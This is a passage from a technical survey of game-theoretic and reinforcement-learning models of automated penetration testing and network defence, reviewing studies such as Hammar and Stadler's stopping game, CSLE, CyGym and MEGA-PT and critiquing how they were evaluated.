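After 16 rounds of fictitious play in the example, an attacker who always chose B would earn 0.94 points against the defender's average policy, while the attacker's own average policy guarantees 0.75. The difference, 0.19, is the exploitability, and it falls to 0.06 after 232 rounds.

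McDonald measures exploitability for one player at a time, by comparing a policy's worst-case result with the value of the game. The coin-tossing defender of the previous section has an exploitability of 0.75 points.

In a large game, the best responses in the formula also come from reinforcement learning. If the learning misses the best response, a stronger opponent could gain more than the measured amount. A low measurement is therefore good evidence only if the search was thorough.

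### Learning on a board of four nodes

In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in a Cyber Security Simulation* (2017), Elderman, Pater and colleagues trained an attacker and a defender against each other on a network of four nodes. The attacker begins at a start node connected to two intermediate nodes, which both connect to the node that holds the data. The attacker wins by taking the data node, and the defender wins by catching the attacker. The winner earns 100 points and the loser loses 100.

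There are ten types of attack. For each type, every node has an attack value, which starts at zero, and a defence value. On each of the three nodes that need defending, nine of the defence values start at 2, and one starts at 0 to represent a security flaw. In each step, the attacker picks a neighbouring node and a type of attack, and raises the node's attack value for that type by 1. The attack succeeds if the attack value is now higher than the defence value. If not, the defender catches the attacker with a probability of 10% for each point of the node's detection value.

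In each step, the defender raises one defence or detection value somewhere on the network. It sees all of these values but not the attacker's position or attack values. The attacker sees only its own attack values on the nodes within reach.

An attacker who knows where the flaws are can win in two steps by taking an intermediate node and then the data node. Both routes end at the data node, so the defender should start there. Raising the weak value from 0 to 1 makes the attacker's first attempt on that flaw fail.

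Elderman and colleagues gave the attacker six ways of choosing actions and the defender eight, and played all 48 combinations. Each combination had ten simulations of 20,000 games, with both players learning throughout unless they acted at random. Most of the methods used Monte Carlo learning, which waits until the end of a game and then moves the estimate for every action in it towards the final result $R$:

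$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[R - Q(s,a)\bigr].$$

Some Monte Carlo agents explored using the ε-greedy or UCB rules. Others used discounted UCB, which gives recent attempts more weight, or Softmax, which picks every action with a probability that rises with its estimated value. The other learning methods were Q-learning and, for the defender only, two neural networks.

When both players acted at random, the defender won about 95% of games, because the attacker has to repeat the same attack to break through most defences and a random attacker rarely does. Learning removed this advantage. The table shows the defender's average share of wins against the five attackers that learned, calculated from the published scores.

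| Defender's method | Games won against learning attackers |
|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, Softmax | 50% |
| Monte Carlo, UCB | 47% |
| Q-learning | 46% |
| Monte Carlo, ε-greedy | 45% |
| Monte Carlo, discounted UCB | 37% |
| Neural network with a hidden layer | 30% |
| Neural network without a hidden layer | 14% |
| Random actions | 3% |

The Softmax defender won about half of its games against the Q-learning attacker, but only because that attacker was weak. All four Monte Carlo attackers won more than half of their games against every defender. When both players used the ε-greedy rule, the win rate kept rising and falling as each adapted to the other, and neither led for long.

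The neural networks did surprisingly badly, given that they had more information. They took all 44 defence and detection values as input, while the defenders with tables ignored the state of the computer network and learned only which of the 44 actions tended to lead to wins. Elderman and colleagues think the neural networks adapted too slowly to an opponent that kept changing.

The scores cover all 20,000 games, so they reflect learning speed as well as the quality of final play. Nobody then froze the trained policies and looked for a best response to them. The results compare learning methods in a simulation and don't show that any of them produces a better tester or defender outside it.

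### Adding reconnaissance

Hammar and Stadler extended this game in 2020. They kept the four nodes but reduced the ten types of attack to four. The attacker starts without knowing the network's layout or weaknesses. A reconnaissance action reveals a node's defence values, and taking a node reveals its neighbours. The defender knows the network and its weaknesses but cannot see the attack.

They tried three scenarios:

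- **Scenario 1:** defences are strong and detection is weak, but every node has one vulnerability.
- **Scenario 2:** the same, except that only one of the two intermediate nodes has a vulnerability.
- **Scenario 3:** both defences and detection are weak everywhere.

Hammar and Stadler trained the agents with PPO, which Simon and colleagues later used for the lone tester, and used neural networks for the policies. They split each action into two choices, first the node and then the type of attack or defence, which cut the number of outputs from 20 to 9. This version did better than ordinary PPO in all three scenarios. Tran later split actions in a similar way.

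Each player first trained against a fixed opponent. The fixed defender always raised the lowest defence value on the network, and the fixed attacker always raised the highest attack value it could see. Training was stable, and the learned policies were mostly deterministic. The attacker scanned a neighbouring node, exploited its weak point and did the same at the data node. The defender strengthened the data node, patched vulnerabilities and learned to predict where the fixed attacker would attack next.

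When both players learned at once, the attacker's win rate settled after about 1,000 updates in scenarios 1 and 2. In scenario 3 it kept swinging, and the swings grew larger during training despite the pool of past opponents. A likely reason is that all nodes in this scenario are equally weak, so the attacker can abandon any route the defender has learned to block without losing anything, much like the attacker who switches between machines A and B.

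The policies that did settle gave several actions a substantial probability, as the theory of zero-sum games would suggest.

Hammar and Stadler conclude that self-play can harden a defence, and they describe the learned strategies as similar to those of humans. They base this comparison on their own inspection of the policies, as no people played the game. They report win rates but not exploitability, so even the settled policies may have weaknesses that neither player found. The trained attacker scans before it exploits, as a human tester does. However, these results also come from a simulation, which represents a type of attack as a number that rises by 1 with every attempt, unlike attacks on a real network.

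### Deciding when to intervene

Hammar and Stadler next built a simpler game that they could connect to measurements. The defender now chooses only when to act, instead of what to do on each node, which makes this an *optimal stopping* problem. Hammar's thesis, *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025), describes how an earlier model with a fixed attacker became a game with an adaptive one. Hammar and Stadler outlined the game in a 2022 workshop paper, *Learning Security Strategies through Game Play and Optimal Stopping*, and presented the full version in *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers* (2023).

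The game has three states: no intrusion, an intrusion under way, and the end. The attacker decides when to start the intrusion and when to break it off. The defender has seven actions, which it must take in a fixed order, from revoking user certificates to blocking all incoming traffic. Each action makes it more likely that an intrusion will fail, and the last one ends the game. With $l$ actions left, the defender's reward in each step is:

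| | No intrusion | Intrusion under way |
|---|---|---|
| Defender waits | 0 | $R_{\text{int}}$ (a loss) |
| Defender acts | $R_{\text{cost}}/l$ (a loss) | $R_{\text{st}}/l$ (a gain) |

The attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's, so the attacker gains when the defender disrupts its own customers unnecessarily, as with the monitoring costs in the previous section. If the attacker abandons the intrusion, the game ends and the attacker's reward for that step is zero.

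The defender sees only security alerts, which legitimate users also trigger, and keeps a belief about the probability that an intrusion is under way. Suppose the belief is 10% and the defender then sees a number of alerts that is three times as likely during an intrusion as otherwise. By Bayes' rule, the belief rises to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.9) = 25%. The attacker sees everything, including the alerts and the defender's actions, so the defender has to prepare for a better-informed opponent.

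Hammar and Stadler prove that if larger numbers of alerts point more strongly to an intrusion, the defender has a best response in which it acts whenever its belief that an intrusion is under way reaches a threshold. The threshold stays the same or rises as the defender uses up its actions. The attacker has a similar best response, based on how likely the defender is to act. A strategy is then a short list of thresholds, seven for the defender and 14 for the attacker, which is far easier to learn than a policy for every possible history of alerts.

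Their algorithm, Threshold Fictitious Self-Play, learns these lists by fictitious play. To find a best response, it shifts all of a player's thresholds slightly in random directions, simulates games with those shifts and with their opposites, and moves the thresholds towards whichever did better. It then adds the result to the player's record of past responses. Exploitability levelled off at a low value after about 100 rounds, much sooner than with a general method that does not use thresholds.

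In the solution, the defender's expected reward is never positive, because the attacker can always stay away or break off the attack. The reward is zero when the defender is certain of an intrusion, since the attacker then leaves, and lowest when the defender believes the probability of an intrusion is about 25%. Hammar and Stadler explain that the attacker wants the defender to be unsure, but not so suspicious that the defender uses up its actions before the attack begins.

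To get realistic alerts, the researchers built an emulated network of 31 devices, with real software running in containers (isolated environments on a shared server) and automated clients using the services. They measured alerts over 23,000 steps of 30 seconds each, about eight days in total, and used the results in the simulator. They then tested the learned strategies on the emulated network.

Intrusions lasted an average of two steps (about a minute) against the learned defender and three against a rule based on Snort, a widely used intrusion detection system. A defender that acted on every alert allowed almost no intrusion time, but only because it had usually blocked everything before an attack began. The learned defender blocked the most attack traffic of the three, and slightly more client traffic than the Snort rule. Both fixed rules did worse as the attacker adapted to them, while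 the learned defender improved.

This is evidence of a better defender, at least compared with two simple rules on one emulated network. It doesn't show that the training produces a better penetration tester, because the attacker learns only when to start and stop, and in between it takes random actions from a fixed list. A defender trained this way has not faced an attacker that chooses quieter actions or a different route.

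### The CSLE platform

*CSLE* (Hammar, 2026) turns this approach into a general platform, the Cyber Security Learning Environment. The user describes a network, and the platform builds a virtual copy of it, called a *digital twin*. Automated attacks on the twin provide data for a simulator, agents learn in the simulator, and the platform then tests the trained agents on the twin. Training directly on the twin would be too slow, because a single attack or reconfiguration can take minutes there but only milliseconds in the simulator.

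Hammar tests the platform on four tasks and treats three of them as games against an adaptive attacker. One is the stopping game, still zero-sum and still with a defender who sees only alerts. Another comes closer to a penetration test. It takes place on a network of 64 devices, where the attacker chooses which nodes to explore and which to compromise, and can compromise a node only after discovering it. The defender can move nodes between zones, change access controls or shut nodes down. In slightly simplified form, the defender maximises

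$$\sum_{t} \gamma^{\,t-1}\bigl(\eta\,u_t - c_t\bigr),$$

where $u_t$ is the value of the services that clients receive, $c_t$ is the cost of compromised nodes and defensive actions, and $\eta$ sets how much service matters compared with security. The attacker minimises the same sum.

The learned strategies did almost as well on the digital twins (realistic copies of networks) as in the simulator, and overall they clearly beat fixed rules. Hammar did not test them on a production network, for safety reasons. CSLE is a tool for building better defenders. It uses attackers to train and test the defence, and Hammar does not compare them with other ways of finding attacks.

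Hammar also proves a limit on how far the simulator can mislead. Suppose that, for any state and pair of actions, the simulator's transition probabilities differ from the real ones by at most $\alpha$ in total, and that no single reward is larger than $\beta$. The expected total reward in the simulator then differs from the real one by at most

$$\frac{\alpha\,\gamma\,\beta}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

This guarantee is weak. With a discount factor of 0.99, as in Hammar's experiments, and rewards of at most 1 point per step, no strategy can earn more than 100 points in total, yet an error of 0.01 in the probabilities allows a gap of 99 points.

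In a more encouraging practical test, Hammar changed one probability in the simulator for the stopping task, and the strategies learned there still did about equally well on the digital twin. But the attacker in this test was fixed, and an adaptive attacker might look for situations in which the simulator is wrong.

### A defender that almost always wins

*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Offensive and Defensive Agents* (Shahid, Ishum and colleagues, 2025) trains an attacker and a defender on a single machine with 10 to 15 ports, of which three to seven are vulnerable. To exploit a vulnerable port, the attacker must send it at least 300 requests from the same address. Switching to a new address helps the attacker avoid detection but resets the count. Ordinary users send 50 to 70 requests per action, which hide the attack.

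The attacker can scan or exploit a port, cancel an exploit, or change its own address. The defender can wait, limit the traffic from an address or to a port, set a trap, or close a port. The attacker gains 100 points for a successful exploit and loses 80 for falling into a trap. The defender gains 100 points for a successful defence, and loses 40 for closing a port and 8 for blocking a legitimate request.

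Within the first 200 games, the defender was earning strongly positive rewards and the attacker strongly negative ones. With the standard settings, the attacker's win rate stayed near zero. Attackers succeeded more often without traps, though the defender could still hold them back by limiting traffic, which disrupted ordinary users more. Raising the number of requests needed for an exploit to 400 reduced the attacker's success further. Shahid and colleagues attribute the defender's advantage partly to its ability to see traffic from all addresses.

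The rewards may also explain much of this. The attacker loses 0.25 points for each exploit attempt. If each attempt adds one request to the count, as the description suggests, an attacker that makes 300 requests loses 75 points and is left with a net reward of at most 25. At 400 requests the net reward is zero, even if the defender does nothing. Giving up is then the right choice for the attacker, and the defender's low losses are weak evidence that it defends well.

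The paper is also unclear about the game and how the agents learned to play it. It defines the attacker's reward as the negative of the defender's, but the points it lists for each do not sum to zero. For example, the defender loses 40 points for closing a port, with no matching gain for the attacker. The paper gives the training length as 20,000 games in one place and 50,000 in another, and describes the agents as both neural networks and tables. Shahid and colleagues did not test the trained defender against a new attacker, so their simulation results do not show that it is reliable.

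### Joint or separate training?

Training against a fixed opponent is quicker and more stable, so joint training is worthwhile only if it produces better policies. McDonald's thesis shows why results against a fixed opponent can mislead. It uses a small network in CybORG, the simulator Tran and colleagues used to test their agents. The attacker starts on a user's machine and has 12 steps to reach an important server. It earns 10 points for each step in which it disrupts the server and fewer points for controlling other machines. The earliest it can disrupt the server is step 8.

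McDonald's first trained defender held an untrained attacker to an average of 0.02 points. The first trained attacker took an average of 56.20 points from an untrained defender. Both results are close to the best possible, but they cannot both show good play, since one player's gain is the other's loss. McDonald then trained 100 generations of each player by fictitious play, at about half an hour per generation. Most of the later policies resembled one another and chose their actions partly at random. McDonald warns that such policies are conservative, because they take a small guaranteed reward over a larger one that depends on the opponent's mistakes.

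*A Multiagent CyberBattleSim for RL Cyber Operation Agents* (Kunz, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) compares training a defender alone with training it jointly with an attacker. The paper adds a defender that can learn to CyberBattleSim, a Microsoft simulator that originally supported only the training of attackers. Within the simulator, both kinds of training strengthened the defence, but the jointly trained defender was better at stopping sophisticated attackers.

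The best learning method may also depend on the opponent. In *Adversarial agent-learning for cybersecurity*, Shashkov, Hemberg and colleagues (2023) trained attackers and defenders with several methods, then played every attacker against every defender. Besides reinforcement learning, they used evolutionary methods, which make random changes to a policy and keep those that help. A combination of the two did better relative to the other methods when attacker and defender trained together than when they trained against opponents that did not learn. In a simple network game the researchers designed, no attacker or defender beat every opponent. A policy's score against its training partner is therefore a poor guide to how it will do against others.

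Joint training prepares a defender for new combinations of the attacks in the simulator, but not for new kinds of attack. *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (2026) makes this criticism of earlier work, including that of Kunz and colleagues, in which the attacker's list of actions is fixed. Real attackers gain new actions whenever someone discovers a vulnerability.

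## Games with hidden information and their simplifications

In a real penetration test, the tester doesn't know what every machine runs or what the defender has noticed, and the defender doesn't know which machines the tester controls. A partially observable stochastic game models this by giving each player its own observations. Each player chooses actions based only on its own *history*, the list of its past actions and observations, which the other player cannot see. Researchers can run self-play on such a game, as Elderman and colleagues did, but computing an equilibrium is much harder.

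### Beliefs about beliefs

A lone tester in a POMDP can replace its history with a belief, because the model specifies how likely each observation is in each state. In a game, that likelihood also depends on the opponent's policy.

Suppose an attack is under way 20% of the time. The defender receives an alert in 60% of the steps in which an attacker scans aggressively, and in 10% of all other steps, including those with a careful scan. If attackers always scan aggressively, the probability of an attack after an alert is

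$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.6}{0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.1} = 60\%.$$

If attackers always scan carefully, the alert carries no information and the probability stays at 20%. The defender therefore can't interpret an alert without knowing the attacker's policy, which depends on how the defender interprets alerts. If the defender responds to every alert, attackers should scan carefully. Most alerts are then false alarms, so the defender should ignore them. Attackers can then go back to scanning aggressively.

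The tester has the same problem. After a failed exploit, it has to work out whether the defender has patched the machine, which depends on what the defender has seen and concluded. So the tester needs a belief about the defender's belief, which is partly about the tester's belief, and so on. *ε-Optimally Solving Zero-Sum POSGs* (2024) explains that neither one player's history nor the two histories together can serve as a shared basis for planning.

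One solution is to track everything that both players might have seen. Escudie, Sabatelli and colleagues (2025), in *ε-Optimally Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum POSGs*, use a probability distribution over the hidden states and both players' histories. A player with $|A|$ actions and $|Z|$ possible observations has

$$(|A|\,|Z|)^t$$

possible histories after $t$ steps. With eight actions and two observations, that is about a million after five steps and about a trillion after ten. Escudie and colleagues prove that the value of the game changes only gradually between similar distributions, so their program can calculate it for a sample and generalise to the rest.

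The researchers tested the program on standard puzzles, such as pursuit on a nine-square grid, with horizons of 2 to 10 steps and a two-hour limit. At seven steps and beyond, one rival method always ran out of time and another ran out of memory on all but the simplest puzzle. The new program found good strategies at seven steps. It also produced strategies at ten steps, but measuring their exploitability took more computation than the researchers had allowed. Even the small data theft scenario of Schwartz and colleagues can last up to 100 steps.

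Better algorithms may not help much, because the problem itself is hard. Goldsmith and Mundhenk, in *Competition adds complexity*, study how hard it is to decide whether a player or team has a policy with a positive expected reward. For one agent in a POMDP, the question is complete for PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, though possibly not in a reasonable time. For two or more agents who cooperate but can't share their observations, it is complete for NEXP, where even checking a proposed solution can take exponential time. For two competing teams, it is complete for a class thought to be harder still.

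The last result requires at least two agents on each team, so it doesn't directly cover one tester against one defender. Goldsmith and Mundhenk leave the one-against-one case open. They also show that if agents respond only to their latest observation, the problem for cooperating agents is no harder than the problem for one agent. This suggests that much of the difficulty comes from letting agents respond to their history of observations.

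### Letting one side see everything

Players do not need to form beliefs about each other's beliefs if one of them knows the other's observations, as the attacker does in Hammar and Stadler's stopping game. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* explains that both players can then calculate the defender's belief. The defender chooses actions based on this belief alone, while the attacker also uses the true state.

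Assuming a fully informed attacker is sensible when designing a defence, but it removes most of what makes penetration testing difficult, because an attacker who already sees everything has no reason to scan. Assuming that the defender sees every action the tester takes would similarly leave the defender nothing to detect.

### A defender reduced to one number

Schwartz and colleagues keep the tester's uncertainty about the network but simplify the defender. They reason that the tester learns about the defender only through changes to the network. The defender's work is either analysis, which does not change the network, or active defence, which does. They can therefore represent everything the tester sees of the defender with the *information-decay factor* $d$, the probability that the defender changes a given fact about the network in one step.

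The state is a list of facts, such as whether a port is open or whether the tester controls a machine. Schwartz, Kurniawati and El-Mahassni, in *Information Decay + POMDP*, a poster on the same work, give the transition rule for fact $j$ when the tester takes action $a$:

$$T_d(s_j' \mid s_j, a) = \begin{cases} T(s_j' \mid s_j, a) & \text{if } a \text{ changes or observes fact } j \\[4pt] \dfrac{d}{|S_j| - 1} & \text{otherwise, if } s_j' \neq s_j \\[4pt] 1 - d & \text{otherwise, if } s_j' = s_j \end{cases}$$

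Here $|S_j|$ is the number of values the fact can take, which is two for a port. All other facts decay, but the facts the tester is working on follow the first line, because in this model the defender can't alter them in the same step.

With $d = 0.1$, a port that the tester has just seen open has a 90% chance of being open one step later. The chance is 66% after five steps, including the possibility that the port closed and reopened, and 55% after ten, barely better than a guess. The tester therefore has reason to use its findings quickly and to repeat old scans. When $d = 0$, findings never go out of date, and the model is the POMDP of Sarraute and colleagues.

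A tester rarely knows in advance how fast the defender works. In the second version of the model, $d$ is therefore a hidden part of the state, and the tester keeps a belief about it. For example, suppose the tester thinks 0.1 and 0.5 are equally likely. It sees an open port, does something else for one step, and finds the port closed. By Bayes' rule, the probability that $d$ is 0.5 rises to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.1} \approx 83\%.$$

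A POMDP solver plans in advance for different beliefs about the network and the defender. The tester then updates its belief during a single attack, without needing thousands of practice attacks. Allowing ten values of $d$ multiplies the number of states by ten.

### How the decay model performed

Schwartz and colleagues tested both versions on two small cases. The first is an attack on a single machine, adapted from the POMDP of Sarraute and colleagues, with a defender who opens and closes ports and changes the operating system at random. The second is the data theft scenario from Lye and Wing's game, on a network of two machines. There the defender either acts at random or follows a policy from a POMDP solver, and has a monitoring action that works 90% of the time. They also ran both cases without a defender. Each experiment simulated 1,000 attacks.

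The tester's reward was fairly steady for $d$ from 0.05 to 0.45. Above about 0.5 it fell faster, because the tester wasted actions on repetition. In the single-machine case with $d$ at 0.7 or more, some testers kept repeating the same few actions and never compromised machines on which those actions didn't work. For a fact with two values, a finding also becomes useless after one step when $d$ is 0.5. At higher values, a tester that has just seen an open port expects it to be closed one step later.

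Against both kinds of defender, the testers that allowed for decay clearly outperformed the one that did not. The version that learned $d$ did about as well as the version with a fixed $d$, even though the researchers chose the best fixed value for each defender after seeing the results. Without a defender, the version that learned $d$ did slightly worse in the data theft case, because it always assigned some probability to something changing.

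Both versions stole the data in 100% of attacks against the planning defender. The discounted reward is a better measure than this success rate, because the tester has 100 steps for an attack that can take as few as five, and the defender can never expel the tester for good. With the discount factor of 0.95, a theft at step 50 is worth only a tenth as much as one at step 5. Both versions also did much better on discounted reward than the tester without decay. But the defender's policy came from a one-player planning problem, so a defender who adapted to these testers might have done better.

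Schwartz and colleagues gave another tester the planning defender's policy in advance and showed it the defender's next action at every step. This tester did better than the others against that defender, but it earned less reward than either decay tester against the random defender, because it had planned for the wrong policy. On this network, the decay testers' rough model of defenders was more robust to a change of defender than an exact model of one policy.

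The decay model leaves out the defender's ability to react. The value of $d$ is the same after a noisy exploit as after a quiet wait, so the tester has no reason to avoid attention unless the modeller adds a penalty for it. The facts also change independently, whereas a defender who found one foothold would probably reset several machines at once. As stated, the rule opens closed ports as often as it closes open ones, though the modeller can choose other probabilities. Because the defender makes no choices, solving the model gives the owner no defence strategy.

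### Fixed defences as terrain

A firewall that stays the same throughout the attack can be modelled without a player or a decay factor. In *Using Cyber Terrain in Reinforcement Learning for Penetration Testing*, Gangupantulu, Cody and colleagues (2021) represent firewalls in the numbers of an ordinary MDP. "Terrain" is a military term for the ground on which a battle takes place, including its obstacles. They object that many attack-graph models take all their numbers from public severity ratings of vulnerabilities, and that agents trained on these models plan unrealistic attacks.

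In their basic model, an attack step succeeds with probability 0.9, 0.6 or 0.3, depending on its rated difficulty. They add firewalls in two alternative ways:

- **Through the reward.** A step that meets a firewall loses between 0.4 and 1.6 points, depending on the service that the firewall blocks.
- **Through the probabilities.** The chance of success is multiplied by 0.01 and then by a factor between 0.2 and 0.8, again depending on the service. An easy step through the most difficult kind of firewall succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.0018, or about once in 556 attempts.

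They trained deep Q-learning agents on a network of 122 machines, whose attack graph had 955 nodes and 2,350 edges. The attack took 62 steps without firewalls, 91 with firewalls modelled as lower rewards and 85 with firewalls modelled as lower probabilities, as the agents looked for ways around them.

The total reward was 221 points without firewalls and 237 with the lower probabilities, so the agent scored higher on the harder network. It collects points at nodes along the way and loses no points for each step, so a detour can increase its total. The total reward is therefore a poor measure of how well the firewalls protect the target. The detours show that the agent responds to the added numbers, but Gangupantulu and colleagues did not compare its routes with those of human attackers.

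This approach gives up both hidden information and an active defender. The group accepts this because POMDPs have not scaled to large networks. They add that an agent with a full view underestimates the effort an attack takes, so it tends to raise false alarms rather than miss dangers. But if the firewall numbers are too harsh, the agent may make the opposite error and avoid a route that a real attacker would use.

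### A small game on each machine

*MEGA-PT* (Ge and Zhu, 2024) keeps the defender's choices but splits the problem into many small games. On each machine, the attacker and the defender take turns. On the web server, for example, the attacker looks for services and asks for higher access rights, and the defender grants or refuses them. Chance, such as the load on the network, can also affect the game. Each game ends with the attacker either staying on that machine or able to try moving to a particular neighbouring one.

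The small games can include hidden information, so a player may be unable to tell some positions apart. This is manageable because each game lasts only a few moves. At the network level, the model is just an MDP whose state is the machine the attacker is on.

The MDP and the small games supply each other's numbers. The outcome of the game on machine $v$ determines how often the attacker tries to move to each neighbour. The MDP determines what each of these outcomes is worth. For an attempt to move from $v$ to $u$, the attacker's payoff is

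$$c\,\bigl[R(u) + \gamma V(u)\bigr] + (1-c)\,\bigl[M + \gamma V(v)\bigr].$$

Here $c$ is the attacker's skill, the probability that a move succeeds, $R(u)$ is the reward for entering $u$, and $M$ is the penalty for failing to move. $V$ is the attacker's expected total reward from a machine onwards. The defender's payoff is the negative of the attacker's. The program solves all the small games, recalculates $V$ and repeats until the results stop changing.

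Ge and Zhu's case study uses a simulated network with a web server, an application server, two user devices and a critical asset. The attacker gains 100 points for shutting down operations and loses 15 for every step in which it fails to move. When the defender followed a fixed policy, an attacker with a skill of 0.2 had a negative expected total from every machine, but more skilled attackers had a positive expected total from some machines.

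Ge and Zhu then let the defender choose the best policy in each small game, knowing that the attacker would respond to it, as in a Stackelberg game. They call this *purple teaming*, the security industry's term for exercises in which attack and defence teams work together. The attacker's expected total was now negative at every skill level they tested, and the web server's risk score fell to zero.

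An attacker can shut down operations even when the risk score is zero. The score is the attacker's expected point total divided by the greatest possible damage, with negative totals counted as zero. Under the fixed defence, the critical asset carries out the attacker's command 60% of the time. An attacker with a skill of 0.2 that has reached the asset therefore has a 0.6 × 0.2 = 12% chance of shutting down operations in each step. It needs about eight steps on average, and nothing in the model removes it before it succeeds. Penalties still bring its expected total to about −6 points, so the risk score is zero. The model also doesn't penalise the defender for refusing requests, although some requests on a real network come from legitimate users.

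The main practical advantage is that a local change requires little recalculation. When Ge and Zhu removed the route from the application server to the critical asset, they only had to solve that server's game again and update the attack across the network. The attacker, which had tried the application server first 70% of the time, now went to the user devices instead. When Ge and Zhu added more user devices, which could all share one solved game, the computing time hardly changed, while a Q-learning agent's rose steeply.

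Part of this speed comes from leaving out the attacker's memory. The Q-learning agent's state included everything the attacker had found, but the MDP in MEGA-PT records only where the attacker is now. So a password from one machine can't help the attacker two machines later, and the attacker earns the reward for entering a machine every time it returns. Ge and Zhu leave partial information and a defence strategy for the whole network to future work.

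*ADAPT* (Lei, Ge and Zhu, 2024) extends the method to machines that the tester knows little about. Each machine has a library of small games, one for each combination of properties, such as its operating system and whether an attacker can bypass its login. When the tester discovers a new property, the program switches to the matching game. This assumes that the library contains a game for every combination, which would mean more than a million games for 20 yes-or-no properties.

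Lei and colleagues' case study is a simulated hospital network. The attacker wants to reach a server that holds a machine-learning model for diagnosing disease and corrupt the model's training data. Against a fixed defence, the model lost about 20% of its accuracy when the attacker's skill was around 0.4, and an attacker with a skill of 1 could ruin it completely. These figures depend on their assumption that the share of corrupted data equals the risk score of the entry point.

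They report that a defender who chooses the best policy lowers the risk score by about 98% compared with the fixed defence. Negative totals again count as zero, and the penalty for failing to move is now 50 points instead of 15. The attack therefore became unprofitable under these rewards, but the score does not measure how often it would succeed.

### Double oracle

Lanier and Vorobeychik (2025), in *CyGym*, keep one game for the whole network, with hidden information on both sides, and look for an approximate equilibrium. Their method builds on *double oracle*, which starts with a small part of the game and adds to it:

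1. Give each player a short list of strategies.
2. Find an equilibrium of the small game in which the players can use only the strategies on their lists.
3. For each player, find a best response to the opponent's equilibrium strategy, without restricting it to the list.
4. Add these responses to the lists and repeat until neither player can improve.

In the earlier game with machines A and B, suppose the attacker's list starts with "attack A" and the defender's with "watch B". The defender's best response is to watch A, so the defender adds "watch A". In the new small game the defender always watches A, so the attacker adds "attack B". Both lists now contain every action, so the next small game is the full game. Its solution is the exact equilibrium, which fictitious play only approaches.

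This example is too small to save any work, since both lists end up containing every strategy. Double oracle is useful when a good equilibrium needs only a few of a huge number of strategies. If neither player has a better response outside the lists, the small game's equilibrium is also an equilibrium of the full game, but the method isn't guaranteed to reach that point quickly.

In a large game, the strategies on the lists are learned policies. The payoffs come from simulated games between these policies, and reinforcement learning searches for the responses. This search is difficult in CyGym because one action can target any combination of machines. With ten machines, there are 1,023 possible combinations, and the player must also choose what to do to the machines. Lanier and Vorobeychik train a neural network to estimate the value of any action. Their program uses the network to choose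 a promising option for each machine separately, then combines these choices into one action.

They acknowledge that this can miss actions that are valuable only in combination, such as attacks on two machines that achieve little separately. The method therefore finds better responses but not necessarily the best ones, and it may stop at a pair of policies that a stronger opponent could exploit. They also replace the players' beliefs, which would be intractable to calculate, with a limited history of recent observations, so a player may forget something that still matters.

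### When better defence doesn't hurt the attacker

The CyGym defender sees how its machines are configured and how unusual their behaviour looks, but not which ones the attacker controls. The attacker knows what it controls and has to probe for the rest. Each machine also has ordinary work to do. The defender's total reward is

$$\sum_w v_w \;-\; \sum_t \sum_i r(x_{i,t}) \;-\; \sum_t c_t.$$

The first term is the value of all completed work. In the second, $r(x_{i,t})$ is what the attacker gains from machine $i$ in step $t$, which is zero if the attacker doesn't control that machine. The last term is the cost of the defender's actions. The attacker receives the second term as a gain, plus points or costs for its own actions. It does not gain from lost work or from the defender's action costs, so the game is general-sum.

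Lanier and Vorobeychik modelled their test on Volt Typhoon, a state-sponsored campaign against critical infrastructure in the United States. The simulated network starts with 10 machines, and a game lasts 30 steps. The attacker starts with control of 40% of the machines and five outside devices. The following table shows the average rewards when the attacker uses its equilibrium policy. The fixed routine in the table is a scan every seven days and a full reset every 30.

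| Defender's policy | Attacker, known exploits | Defender, known exploits | Attacker, one secret exploit | Defender, one secret exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 1,328 | −14.7 | 612 | −32.4 |
| No defence | 1,274 | −38.4 | 954 | −108.4 |
| Fixed routine | 840 | −442.2 | 780 | −1,500.1 |

With known exploits, the fixed routine reduces the attacker's gains most but is by far the worst choice for the defender, because the resets destroy so much work. It would rank as the best defence in a zero-sum model that measured only the attacker's gains. The equilibrium defence is better for the defender than no defence, but the attacker also scores slightly higher against it than against no defence, possibly because the attacker receives points for each new compromise and can score again on a machine that the defender has cleaned.

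Most of the attacker's reward comes from its head start. An attacker that did nothing still earned 971 points against the equilibrium defence, or 73% of what the equilibrium attacker earned.

Lanier and Vorobeychik say the results confirm that the policies form an approximate equilibrium, since each did better against the other than simple alternatives did. This is weak evidence, because they report only a few alternatives and no separate search for stronger opponents. The equilibrium attacker is also not the best choice against every defender. Against the fixed routine, with known exploits, it earned 840 points, while an attacker that acted at random earned 1,044.

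In further experiments, the defender scanned less when the machines' work was more valuable or when defence cost more, and it stopped defending when the cost was very high. It also scanned less on larger networks, where each scan covered a smaller share of the machines, even though the attacker controlled more of them.

### Exploits the defender doesn't know about

Most game models give both players a full list of the attacker's actions. This is unrealistic for a *zero-day*, an exploit for a vulnerability that the defender doesn't yet know about. CyGym treats it like a hidden card. At the start of the game, chance draws an exploit $z$ from a distribution $D$ that both players know, but only the attacker sees which one it is. The attacker's policy can depend on $z$. The defender has to choose a single policy $\pi_d$ with a high average reward over all the possibilities,

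$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\bigl[\,U_d(\pi_a, \pi_d;\, z)\,\bigr],$$

where $U_d$ is the defender's expected reward and $\pi_a$ is the attacker's policy. Once the attacker uses the exploit, the defender knows about it, so the attacker has to consider when to give up the secret.

This partly answers the criticism that trained defenders face only a fixed set of attacks. But the defender still knows every exploit the attacker might have and how likely each one is, so the game can't include exploits that nobody listed in advance.

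The right half of the table shows the results with one secret exploit. The equilibrium defence now greatly reduces the attacker's reward compared with no defence, from 954 points to 612. The secret exploit may not be the reason, because Lanier and Vorobeychik also cut the value of work to a hundredth of its earlier level for this experiment. The defender therefore lost much less by interrupting work to defend the network.

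They then varied the number of exploits the attacker might have drawn. When the number of flaws in the network stayed the same, a longer list of possible exploits helped the defender, because the attacker's one secret exploit was less likely to work on any given machine. When the number of flaws grew with the list, a longer list helped the attacker. In both cases, knowing one of the possible exploits in advance helped the defender most when the list was short, because the attacker was then more likely to have that exploit.

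## Comparisons with human testers

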